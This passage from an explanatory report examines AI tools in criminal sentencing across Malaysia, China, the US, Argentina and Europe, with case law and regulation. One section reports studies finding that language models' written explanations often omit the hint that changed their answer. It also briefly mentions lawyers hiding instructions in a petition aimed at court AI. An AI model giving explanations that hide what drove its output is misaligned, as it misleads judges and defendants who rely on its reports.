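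When a prosecutor does that, however, the defence hears the claim and can cite other cases. It is less clear that the defence can respond to the tool's output. Before the launch, the courts said that prosecutors and lawyers would also be able to learn the likely outcome in advance, according to OpenGov Asia's *Sarawak courts to deploy Artificial Intelligence*. But when the tool reached Peninsular Malaysia in 2021, its guidelines were for judges' internal use, and the Malaysian Bar had not received them.

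That expansion began in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam with 20 offences, and the courts planned to extend it to the other recorded offences by April 2022. The tool still based its recommendations on cases from Sabah and Sarawak, which may be a poor guide to sentencing in the capital. In one assault case there, the tool recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the magistrate imposed 1,800.

Accounts conflict on where the tool is now used. *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (University of Sydney, 2025) described it in June as gradually spreading across the peninsula. Six months later, Malaysia's Chief Justice said that courts in Sabah and Sarawak were using it and that the judiciary was still "exploring" its use in the peninsula (Malay Mail, 2025). The Chief Justice is more likely to be right, which suggests that the expansion stalled after the trial.

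### Chinese tools for judges and prosecutors

Chinese courts have experimented with sentencing software since 2006, when a district court in Shandong Province introduced a program. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* describes a later design that several places have adopted. In a drink-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases, which the judge is free to ignore.

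A platform in Jiangsu Province also checks the judge's sentence against a prediction. It calculates a "deviance ratio" between the two and issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the ratio is the gap divided by the predicted term, and a court in Hunan had such a tool when it sentenced Deng. If the tool missed the provincial notice, as PLJP did, and predicted 18 months, the court's correct sentence of 36 would give

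|36 − 18| / 18 = 100%

and would probably set off a warning. A better predictor would instead warn a judge who had missed the notice, so the value of the warnings depends on how accurate the predictions are.

These warnings come after the judge has chosen a sentence, so they can't anchor the judge's initial choice. But a judge who expects a superior to notice the warnings has a reason to keep sentences close to the average. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) argues that China's digitised courts, which officials call "smart courts", are partly a means of supervising judges.

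Shanghai's High People's Court built the "206" system with the technology company iFlytek. The system checks whether a criminal file contains all the required evidence, and it recommends similar cases and sentences to prosecutors and judges. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, studied it using data from the city's prosecutors. The system was trained on past verdicts and uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the crime.

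Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. The system may have improved the recommendations, but prosecutors may also have used it more in routine cases, where judges would have agreed with them anyway. Judges can consult the same system, so some of the extra agreement may come from the prosecutor and the judge seeing the same number. A judge's acceptance shows only that the prosecutor predicted the judge's decision well.

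Wu and Lin also report that prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the system's number once they had seen it. The number can therefore affect a sentence before any judge reads the file. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now involve plea leniency, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter recommended sentence. Prosecutors may tell a defendant that the system predicts three to five years, for example, and offer the lower end. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. If a prosecutor had told Deng to expect three to five years, his lawyer could not have checked whether the prediction accounted for the victim's forgiveness.

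Courts adopted language models more recently. China's Supreme People's Court introduced its own, called Faxin, in November 2024 (Sprick, 2026, *AI for China's Courts*). The best-documented use is in Shenzhen, where Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges consistently make an initial decision, have the model write reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. The Shenzhen system now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, and courts in dozens more cities are due to adopt it (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*).

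Deciding first protects the judge from anchoring on a machine's number, but a model that writes reasons for a decision it has been given can probably write them for a wrong one too. If a judge had missed the Hunan notice and given Deng 18 months, the model could have produced a fluent justification citing Article 266. A judge who has to write the reasons may notice that they don't work, and this arrangement removes much of that check. Zhao Juhua, the president of the Shenzhen court, told Newsgd that judges must review and modify the drafts and remain responsible for the ruling. The court and two research institutes have since published guidelines for using agents in courts, which also treat AI as an auxiliary tool, according to SRIBD, one of the institutes.

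Some prosecutors use language models for work that affects sentences more directly. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that several jurisdictions had begun using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in part to help prosecutors assess ranges for prison terms and fines. In Anhui Province, prosecutors have had a province-wide system since April 2025 that reviews files, drafts documents and recommends statutes. Such a system can affect a sentence even if it doesn't propose one, because the choice of statute determines the sentencing range. *SPP advances intelligent prosecution for high-quality case handling* (Supreme People's Procuratorate, 2026) describes a conference that the national prosecution service held in March 2026 to promote software that fills in case files automatically. If the software enters a wrong sum, it could mislead everyone who reads the file later.

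### What American judges use chatbots for

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. If none of the other 390 had used an AI tool in their work, the share of the whole sample who had would be about 14%.

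The most common task was legal research, which 30% of the judges reported. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% of the judges used specialised legal tools daily and 0.9%, or one judge, used general chatbots daily. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that about a third of judges let their staff use AI.

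These figures are weak evidence about sentencing. The sample includes bankruptcy judges, who don't sentence anyone, and the reported tasks are mostly preparatory. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) mentions drafting jury instructions, summaries of procedural history and questions for hearings. Early adopters interviewed by the National Center for State Courts for *Judicial use of generative AI* also said they kept to low-risk or administrative work. Research can still bear on a prison term, as Judge Newsom's questions about "physically restrained" did.

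AI can also affect an American case before a judge sees it. Police departments are starting to use software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026). If a draft described a push as a punch and the officer didn't correct it, the mistake could make the offence look more serious at sentencing, even if the judge never used AI.

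### Time saved and sentences given

Most published results from these systems concern speed. Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, which the court says was 249 more than the year before. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the time to prepare a document there fell from an hour to under five minutes. The Hainan High People's Court says its drafting system has cut the time to produce a judgment by more than half. Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance in Shanghai took 23% less time.

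Courts have an interest in reporting success, and judges may finish more cases because the cases are simpler or the hours are longer. *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (Lou, 2025) provides stronger evidence by estimating the causal effect of two reforms in Chinese courts, automatic transcription and trials without a clerk. Both made trials more efficient without adding to judges' workload. These results are good evidence about transcription, but not about whether sentences became fairer.

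The time saved can itself be a concern. Abang Iskandar told Liew that a judge needs at least an hour to read the past cases submitted by the two sides, while the Malaysian tool produces a recommendation in a few minutes. During that hour, the judge considers the precedents that favour a lighter sentence. A judge who reads the recommendation instead saves time by giving the defence less of a hearing.

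Wu and Lin say that the Shanghai system appears to make sentencing more consistent, but they warn that a system trained on past verdicts can entrench old biases.

Evidence about the sentences themselves would have to come from a study more like the Virginia one, and Malaysia offers a chance to do one. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak had the tool 17 months before courts in Kuala Lumpur, at first for only two offences. Researchers could compare how drug sentences changed in the two regions over those months to see whether the tool narrowed the differences between magistrates or moved all their sentences in one direction. They could also check how often appeal courts reduced sentences that followed a recommendation, and whether foreigners or unemployed people received longer terms than before for the same quantity of drugs.

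## Due process: what a defendant can know, challenge and appeal

When Hamid Ismail appealed against his client's sentence in Sabah, he knew that a tool had recommended it, but defence lawyers in Shanghai often don't know that prosecutors have used one. Few courts have decided what a defendant can do in either situation, so a defendant's options depend mostly on older rules about human advice. These rules are part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, in the United States, and part of the right to a fair trial in Europe.

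### Accurate information and a chance to answer

In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), a man pleaded guilty to burglary and robbery in Pennsylvania without a lawyer. Before sentencing him, the judge recited his criminal record and included charges that had ended in acquittal or dismissal. The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside because it rested on materially false assumptions, which the man had no lawyer to correct. Even a sentence of lawful length could violate due process if the judge reached it this way.

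A year later, in *Williams v. New York*, the Court gave judges wide freedom to choose their sources. A jury had convicted Samuel Williams of murder and recommended life imprisonment. The judge sentenced him to death, partly because a probation report linked him to about 30 burglaries of which he had never been convicted. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that a judge needs to know about an offender's whole life and would lose most of that information if every informant had to testify in open court. The judge had described the report's contents in court, and Williams's lawyers had not disputed them.

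*Gardner v. Florida* (1977) limited that freedom. A Florida judge rejected a jury's recommendation of life imprisonment and sentenced the defendant to death after reading a presentence report that the defence never saw in full. The Supreme Court set the sentence aside. The leading opinion held that a court may not impose a death sentence based on information the defendant had no opportunity to deny or explain. Only three justices joined that opinion, and it concerned a death sentence, so lower courts have had to decide how far it applies to prison terms.

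Under *Williams*, a judge could probably consult a language model as one source among many. A defendant could challenge the sentence under *Townsend* if the judge relied on a factual error in the model's output, such as someone else's conviction. A proposed term of 48 months is harder to challenge because it is an opinion, which can't be false. But a statement that courts usually give 48 months could be false, and a lawyer could check it against other cases.

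In American federal courts, the defence also receives the probation officer's presentence report, but the court may keep the officer's recommended sentence confidential. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld this practice in *United States v. Baldrich* (2006), on the understanding that the defendant sees the facts behind the recommendation. A prosecutor defending a confidential machine recommendation would surely cite that case. But nobody can say which facts in a long case file led a language model to recommend a particular sentence, so a court can't easily disclose those facts while keeping the recommendation confidential.

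### The secret score in *Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied these rules to an algorithm in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from the risk tool COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among other reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

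Loomis first argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy, because the developer treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that the scores came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that he could check and dispute those inputs because he had the report.

He also argued that the scores denied him an individualized sentence, since they describe how people with similar characteristics behave. The court accepted that the scores rest on data about groups, and suggested that a sentence based mainly on them might violate due process. But it allowed judges to consider them alongside other information about the defendant.

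Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS used his gender. The court accepted that using gender makes the forecasts more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender in sentencing him. The trial judge had said after sentencing that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

The court nevertheless barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the scores. It also required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, for example that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the lawyers on both sides could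 answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked.

### What carries over to a language model

The answer to Loomis's first argument only partly applies to a language model. If a court discloses the text it gave a pipeline, the defendant can check that text for mistakes, as Loomis could check his questionnaire. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals treated this kind of disclosure as a minimum, and ruled for a defendant after the trial court refused to show him the questions and answers behind his risk score. But a case file contains thousands of details, and a defendant who sees them all still doesn't know which ones affected the sentence. The models in *LLMs on Trial* changed their sentences in response to irrelevant details such as the judge's savings.

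Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, knew how much weight its tool gave each factor and chose not to reveal it, so a court could have ordered disclosure. The developer of a language model has no such list of weights to disclose. Even if it published every parameter, as developers of open models do, the defendant still would not know why the model proposed 48 months instead of 40.

A language model is easier to test, though. A defence expert with access to it could run a counterfactual audit on the defendant's own case, changing one fact at a time to see whether the sentence changes. Permission to run such tests would be more useful to a defendant than a copy of the model's parameters.

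The court's answer in *Loomis* to the argument about individual sentences applies less well to a proposed term, which, unlike a risk score, covers the judge's whole decision. *Loomis* also forbids judges to use risk scores to set the length of a sentence, which is the only purpose of a proposed term. A prosecutor could reply that the court restricted COMPAS partly because its makers had designed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing. A tool made for sentencing might then face looser limits, but it would also be closer to doing the judge's job.

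The argument for using gender in risk scores is the one that applies least to sentencing by language models. A risk score that takes account of gender may predict reoffending better, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was not predicting women's behaviour when it gave them longer sentences for the same crime. A court could at most say that a model that takes account of gender imitates past sentences more closely, which is no justification if those sentences were biased.

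### Fair hearings and reasons in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It applies to sentencing as well as to the decision on guilt. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on a sentence informed by a machine, but some of its older judgments suggest how it might rule.

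The European Court of Human Rights set its standard for reasons in cases such as *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), in which a military officer had to file his appeal before he received the Greek court's full reasoning. The European Court found a violation because judges must state their grounds clearly enough for a defendant to use a right of appeal, though they do not have to answer every argument in detail. In sentencing, this probably means that the judge must explain the prison term, but not how a program arrived at a suggestion.

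The right to comment on material before the court may help a defendant more. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a civil case, a lower court sent its comments on an appeal to the Swiss Federal Court, which did not pass them on to the appellant. The European Court found a violation without deciding whether the comments had changed the result, because litigants should be able to respond to every document in the file. Later judgments have been less strict where a response could not have affected the result.

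It is unclear whether a machine's recommendation counts as a document in the file. A defendant would compare it to the Swiss comments, because it comes from outside the panel of judges, while a government would compare it to a judge's private notes, which may stay secret. In *Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd v. France* (1998), the Court found it unfair that an internal report and draft judgment went to the state's law officer but not to the appellants. A European court would therefore have trouble defending an arrangement like Shanghai's, in which prosecutors see the system's number and defence lawyers don't.

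### Esquel: a chatbot's reply in a judgment

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The sentence was two years and six months in prison. The man appealed, mainly disputing the evidence that he was the burglar. His lawyer had also argued that the sentence was too long, but dropped that argument at the hearing.

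In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (October 2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel explained that they had discovered the use of AI themselves, as neither side had mentioned it. The judgment under appeal still contained a chatbot's line, just before section IV, saying that the section was ready to copy and paste. Section IV rejected the defence's objections to the most important evidence in the case, which was the security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images.

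The chamber annulled the judgment and ordered a new trial before a different judge. It did not know which chatbot the original judge had used or what the judge had asked, so neither it nor the parties could trace the reasoning. It suspected the judge had delegated the decision. The judge had also failed to disclose the chatbot's help and had apparently given it the names of people in the case, contrary to the province's rules for courts, set out in Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). One appeal judge noticed that the section said the footage had been played at the trial, but the prosecution had never played it.

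The annulment was widely reported, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* (2025) records it along with an ethics investigation of the judge. But the prosecutors challenged the annulment, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*.

The higher court held that an appeal reviews the reasons a judge gives, not how the judge came to them. Deliberation is secret, so a judge does not have to list the materials that went into it. The rules on AI bind judges, but a breach annuls a judgment only if it seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or caused the defendant concrete harm. Being unable to reconstruct how the judge wrote the text does not prove either. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original appeal.

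The reversal makes it hard for a defendant in Chubut to challenge a prison term on the ground that a machine chose it. The court said in the same ruling that a judge must reason independently and may not delegate a decision, so proof that a machine chose the term should still matter. But a defendant would usually need the prompts and replies to prove it, and the court has decided that the secrecy of deliberation protects them.

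The two Esquel rulings differ on whether hidden use of AI is a defect in itself. Neither concerned the length of the sentence or a program built to recommend one. Another Argentine court, in Morón, has since taken a position close to that of Chubut's highest court, though its case concerned a lawyer's use of AI. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that the lawyer had left fragments of a chatbot conversation in an appeal, and that the court held that using AI is not a separate ground for annulment without some harm.

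In a 2024 ruling, Colombia's Constitutional Court had already allowed judges to use such tools under certain conditions. *Copiar y pegar*, by Giammalva Bonfigli, compares that ruling with the Esquel annulment. Both courts invoked the right to a decision by the judge appointed by law. The judge in the Colombian case had used ChatGPT after reaching and justifying a decision, which made it easier for the court to find that the decision was the judge's own.

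### Payne: citations copied from a prosecutor's draft

Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for killing a driver she had chased after a hit-and-run. In September 2025 the trial court denied her a new trial, in an order that a prosecutor had largely drafted. At her appeal hearing, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor that at least five of the cases the order cited did not exist and at least five more did not support the point they were cited for, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.

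The prosecutor first answered that the court had revised her draft and that she did not believe the citations came from her version. She later admitted that she had used AI to write the draft and had not checked the citations. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (May 2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. It also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and ordered the State to hand over its communications with the trial court about the draft.

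The justices cancelled the order because of the number of false citations, without asking whether the trial court would have refused the new trial anyway. In that respect they were much stricter than Chubut's highest court, perhaps because citing a nonexistent case is an error in the stated reasons, which even the Chubut court would review.

Payne's conviction and sentence still stand because the court did not reach the merits of her appeal. The ruling also gives defendants little help in challenging a recommended term based on real statutes and precedents. It matters mainly for drafting, because a judge who signs a machine's draft risks adopting its mistakes. The justices urged trial courts to keep possible AI use in mind when reviewing proposed orders.

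### Horcasitas: a victim recreated by AI

In *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals cancelled a sentence because of AI-generated material, though the material was not a sentencing recommendation. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey forgave his killer. Pelkey's sister told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had written the words.

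Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the judge imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available, after the defence had asked for 7 and the prosecution for 9. The judge said he loved the AI video and found the forgiveness genuine.

On 30 September 2026 the appeal court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The video was unreliable because it presented what the sister imagined as if it came from the victim. Everyone in court knew that AI had produced it, but the judges held that no disclaimer could cure that defect. They could not tell exactly how the video had affected the length of the sentence. Brown (2026) reports in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that it was enough that the sentencing judge had relied on the video and that the resulting prejudice made the sentencing fundamentally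 unfair.

The video harmed the defendant even though its message was one of forgiveness. It may have made the loss more vivid, or it may have had no effect on the number of months in his sentence. The court did not insist on knowing which, and that helps other defendants. At least in Arizona, a defendant who could show that a judge relied on an unreliable machine recommendation might not have to prove how many months it added.

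To make that argument, the defendant would still have to show that the recommendation was unreliable. Unlike the video, a proposed term does not attribute invented words to a real person. The nearest equivalent would be an output that misrepresents its source, such as a summary that attributes an invented remark to a witness or a "usual sentence" based on cases the model made up.

The remedy may also change very little. Gault reports that the same judge will resentence Horcasitas, and Pelkey's sister is prepared to read out the same words herself.

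### Appealing against a recommendation nobody mentioned

All three cases left visible evidence of AI use. The Esquel judge forgot to delete a line, the citations in Payne's case could not be traced, and Pelkey's family played the video in open court. If a judge asked a pipeline for a proposed sentence, received a figure of 48 months and imposed it without mentioning the pipeline, nothing in the judgment would alert the defence, because a number has no writing style to recognise and no citations to check.

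The defence has the best chance of learning whether the judge, the prosecution or the probation service has used a language-model tool if it asks on the record before sentencing. But a judge may not have to answer. In Chubut, the secrecy of deliberation would probably allow the judge to refuse. Elsewhere, the duty to answer may depend on whether a court rule requires disclosure.

Objecting early also affects the burden of proof. In *State v. Betrue* (2025), the Arizona Court of Appeals explained that if a defendant objected at trial, the State must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not affect the verdict or sentence. Without an objection, the court looks only for fundamental error, which is a harder test for the defendant. Horcasitas met that test after failing to object to the video, but he could have objected. Defendants can't object to a recommendation they don't know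 about, so applying the rule strictly would give an advantage to courts that conceal their tools.

If the use does come to light, the defence needs the records of that particular run.

| Record | What the defence could learn |
|---|---|
| Case text given to the pipeline | Whether a fact was wrong or missing |
| Instructions to each agent | Whether they ignored a factor or favoured severity |
| Model version and settings | How to run the same system again |
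| Statutes, guidelines and precedents found | Whether the search missed a local rule |
| Output of each agent | Where an error first appeared |
| The judge's first figure, if any | Whether the judge moved towards the proposal |

A court that plans ahead will save the records automatically. A judge who types a question into an ordinary chatbot may delete the conversation, and the supplier may later withdraw the model. Suppliers may also claim trade secrecy, as Northpointe did. Georgia's order in Payne's case is a helpful precedent for disclosure, but it covers messages between a prosecutor and a court, not a judge's own exchanges with a language model.

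The defence then has to show that the judge relied on the output. Documents can help if the machine wrote a draft. Law&Crime reports that the State's proposed order in Payne's case ran to 37 pages and the court's final order to 33. Comparing the two should show what the judge kept and cut. A similar comparison isn't possible when the output is only a number. If the machine proposes 48 months and the judge imposes 48, the judge may have copied the proposal or may have chosen 48 anyway.

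To show that an error in the input mattered, an expert could correct it and run the pipeline again. One new run would prove little, because the answers can vary as widely as Mixtral's did in the theft cases. Suppose that one run in 50 of some pipeline gives a term as long as the one the defendant received. The chance that 50 new runs all fail to produce such a term is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Failing to reproduce the recommendation might therefore show that the judge received an unusually harsh answer by chance. It would not show that the record of the recommendation was false, but evidence of a chance result would be more useful to the defence.

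Comparing many runs with the error to many without it would show its average effect. On the assumptions used for the bias audits, 140 runs of each version should be enough to detect a two-month difference. At LexGuard's cost of about 8 cents a run, that would come to roughly $22, far less than a lawyer's fee. But a court would still have to decide whether an error that adds two months on average harmed this defendant. Horcasitas's case suggests that a court can accept some uncertainty on that point.

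Appeal courts also give trial judges a wide margin on the length of a sentence. American federal courts ask whether the sentence was reasonable, and may presume that one within the guideline range is reasonable. English courts generally intervene only if a sentence is manifestly excessive or wrong in principle. A five-year sentence that is four months too long would normally survive either test. Appeal courts readily correct the use of the wrong statutory range, because that is a legal error. The benchmarks suggest that pipelines usually choose the right law and make most of their errors in the length of the sentence, which are harder for defendants to correct on appeal.

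A defendant can partly avoid this deference by challenging the procedure. Townsend and Horcasitas both won new sentencing hearings without showing that their terms were too long. A defendant challenging a machine recommendation this way would argue that it relied on a false fact, that the output was unreliable or that the defendant had no opportunity to respond.

### What a pipeline's written record proves

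A pipeline produces far more text than a chatbot that returns only a number. JurisMMA produces notes, search results, a first judgment and sometimes an appeal. If the notes give the defendant a previous conviction that belongs to someone else, a lawyer can find the mistake in minutes. But this text mixes records of what the pipeline did with passages that are only a model's account of why it did it.

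A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what changed the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added a line to test questions suggesting that the user favored a wrong answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points, and its explanations almost never mentioned the suggestion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint in the question changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These are old models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

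A prosecutor's demand could influence a model in the way the suggested answer does. The model might propose a longer term because the file contains a demand for five years, but justify the term entirely by the harm and the guidelines. The defence could then refute the whole explanation without addressing the demand's influence. Posner raised this worry about machine judges, though an expert could test for it by deleting the demand and running the case again.

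Records made by conventional programs are more trustworthy than a model's explanations. If MSR²'s search log shows no guideline after Article 266, the model did not look one up, even if its explanation cites one. It might still have drawn the Hunan threshold from its training data. In a rule-engine pipeline, the solver's log shows the steps that determined the sentencing range, but not always those that determined the exact number of months.

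A written record is therefore most useful for finding wrong facts and missing rules, which are also the mistakes courts are most willing to correct. It is less useful for understanding why the proposal was 48 months when 42 would have been equally lawful.

### Whether the judge's own reasons cure the defect

The usual answer to all these complaints is that the judge gave reasons, and the appeal court can review them. Chubut's highest court took this view, and it is part of the reasoning in *Loomis*. It has considerable merit. Judges have always absorbed ideas from clerks, colleagues and books without listing them in the judgment. If every such influence were open to challenge, appeals would become investigations of the judge's thinking. And if lawful reasons fully support a sentence, a new hearing may just produce the same sentence.

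Whether reasons can do this depends on how precisely they lead to the sentence. Suppose a Chinese court uses a pipeline that wrongly records a previous conviction. The right base sentence is 40 months, no other adjustment applies, and the pipeline adds 20% for repeat offending:

40 × 1.2 = 48 months

The judge sees only the proposal of 48 months and imposes it. If the judgment cites the seriousness of the fraud, the victim's loss and the need for deterrence, those reasons are all lawful and an appeal court may find nothing wrong. But the same reasons would support 40 months just as well, so they can't show that the false conviction made no difference, and they make the eight extra months harder to detect.

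The reasons would make errors easier to spot if the judge had to set out the calculation. If the base sentence was 40 months, no adjustments applied and the final sentence was 48 months, the judge or the defence would notice the discrepancy. China's percentage adjustments make such a calculation possible. Under the English guidelines or the American statutory factors, a judge can explain a sentence carefully and readers may still be unable to derive the exact number.

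In Loomis's case, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without the risk score. Such an assurance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a number can influence people who consider it irrelevant, as in the dice experiment. Reasons drafted by a model, as in Shenzhen, are even weaker evidence that the judge decided independently.

Horcasitas's case is also hard to reconcile with the idea that other reasons cure the defect. According to Pelkey's sister, the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although the passage quoted in the opinion refers to it several times. Even if she is right, the judge's other reasons were not enough to uphold the sentence once the appeal court found that he had relied on the video.

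Giving reasons afterwards also does not restore the chance to respond that *Gardner* protects. In the example, the defendant knows that the earlier conviction is not his. If the judge disclosed the pipeline's notes before the hearing, his lawyer could easily correct the mistake, and the judge could then explain why the term was 40 months.

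## Who answers for the sentence: laws and court rules

A defendant who wins an appeal may get a new sentence, but the ruling often doesn't settle who was responsible for the old one. In the case of the pipeline that recorded someone else's conviction and proposed 48 months instead of 40, the prosecutor may have put the wrong record in the file, or the backbone model may have misread the right one. The developer may not have built in a check on names. The court may have bought the system without testing it on real files, and the judge signed the sentence without noticing the error. The prosecutor, developer, court and judge can each truthfully say that someone else could have caught it.

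### Suing the judge or the vendor

American judges are almost completely immune from claims for damages. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him, because approving the request was a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked jurisdiction. Sentencing is also a judicial act, so a judge who copied a sentence length from a chatbot would almost certainly be immune. The usual justification is that judges who feared lawsuits would decide timidly, and that appeals can correct their errors.

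In China, judges bear lifelong responsibility for the quality of the cases they decide, though they mostly face discipline rather than damages. This responsibility gives judges a reason to check a machine's proposed sentence carefully, but it may also encourage them to accept the proposal, since a sentence that matches the software's figure is easier to defend later.

Vendors don't have a judge's immunity, but suing them is hard. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the PSA, the bail tool, after a man released in New Jersey was accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court ruled that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, partly because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and partly because it consisted of information and guidance. A company that sells a sentencing pipeline would lose the first argument, but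 it could still point out that the judge was free to ignore the proposed sentence.

The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product if the software reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover eight extra months in prison unless they cause a medically recognised illness.

So far, the people punished for misusing AI in court have mostly been those who supplied the text, such as the Brazilian lawyers who hid instructions in a petition and the prosecutor in Payne's case. Courts can punish them easily because, unlike model suppliers, they appear before the court and have professional duties to it.

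### What the rules require

Because damages are so hard to win, defendants depend mainly on rules that apply before or during sentencing. These rules differ in whether they bar judges from delegating the decision, require courts to tell the parties about AI use, require testing before use, or require records.

| Rule | Human must decide | Disclosure to the parties | Testing before use | Records |
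|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | Yes | General information about each tool | In principle | No set period |
| Colombia, Constitutional Court ruling (2024) | Yes | Yes | No, but judges must verify outputs | Through disclosure |
| Brazil, National Council of Justice resolution (2025) | Yes | Optional | Impact assessment for high-risk tools | Automatic |
| India, Kerala High Court policy (2025) | Yes | No | Approved tools only | Yes |
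| Virginia statute (2025) | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, main duties from December 2027 | Human must be able to override | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, by the developer | At least six months |

In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published nonbinding guidelines for courts that recommend human oversight, transparency and systems that outsiders can audit.

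### The European rules and their delay

The AI Act sets the most detailed duties, which apply to systems it classes as "high-risk", including those meant to help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, gives the risk of bias, errors and opacity as the reason for this classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists, as examples of high-risk systems, programs that draft judgments and programs that read the facts of a case and suggest how precedents apply to them. It does not classify transcription or keyword search as high-risk. The draft, dated 19 May 2026, is not strictly binding, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Act Update*, but regulators will probably follow it.

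The Commission would assess a system with several parts as a whole. A program that only extracts facts from claims could be exempt, but not if it belongs to a system that also finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision. The developer of a pipeline like JurisMMA therefore couldn't avoid the rules by describing each agent as a small separate tool.

Ordinary chatbots are a bigger gap. A system's classification depends on what its maker intended it for, and under the draft the circumstances in which a judge uses it are not decisive. The chatbot in Esquel would not have become high-risk just because a judge used it.

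Prosecutors' tools are also hard to classify. The draft lists prosecutors among law enforcement authorities, and the Act's high-risk uses for law enforcement include assessing evidence and the risk of reoffending, but not proposing a sentence. A system like Shanghai's might therefore be high-risk only if it profiles the defendant or if the prosecutor also counts as a judicial authority, which could vary by country.

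Under the Act, a developer that builds a sentencing tool on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company about the information and technical access it needs. If someone turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original maker has to help, for example by disclosing known ways the system fails. But the maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do this.

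None of the main duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. The EU blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisory bodies. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a sentencing tool in November 2027 could run it for almost three years without meeting these duties.

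### Requiring a human to decide

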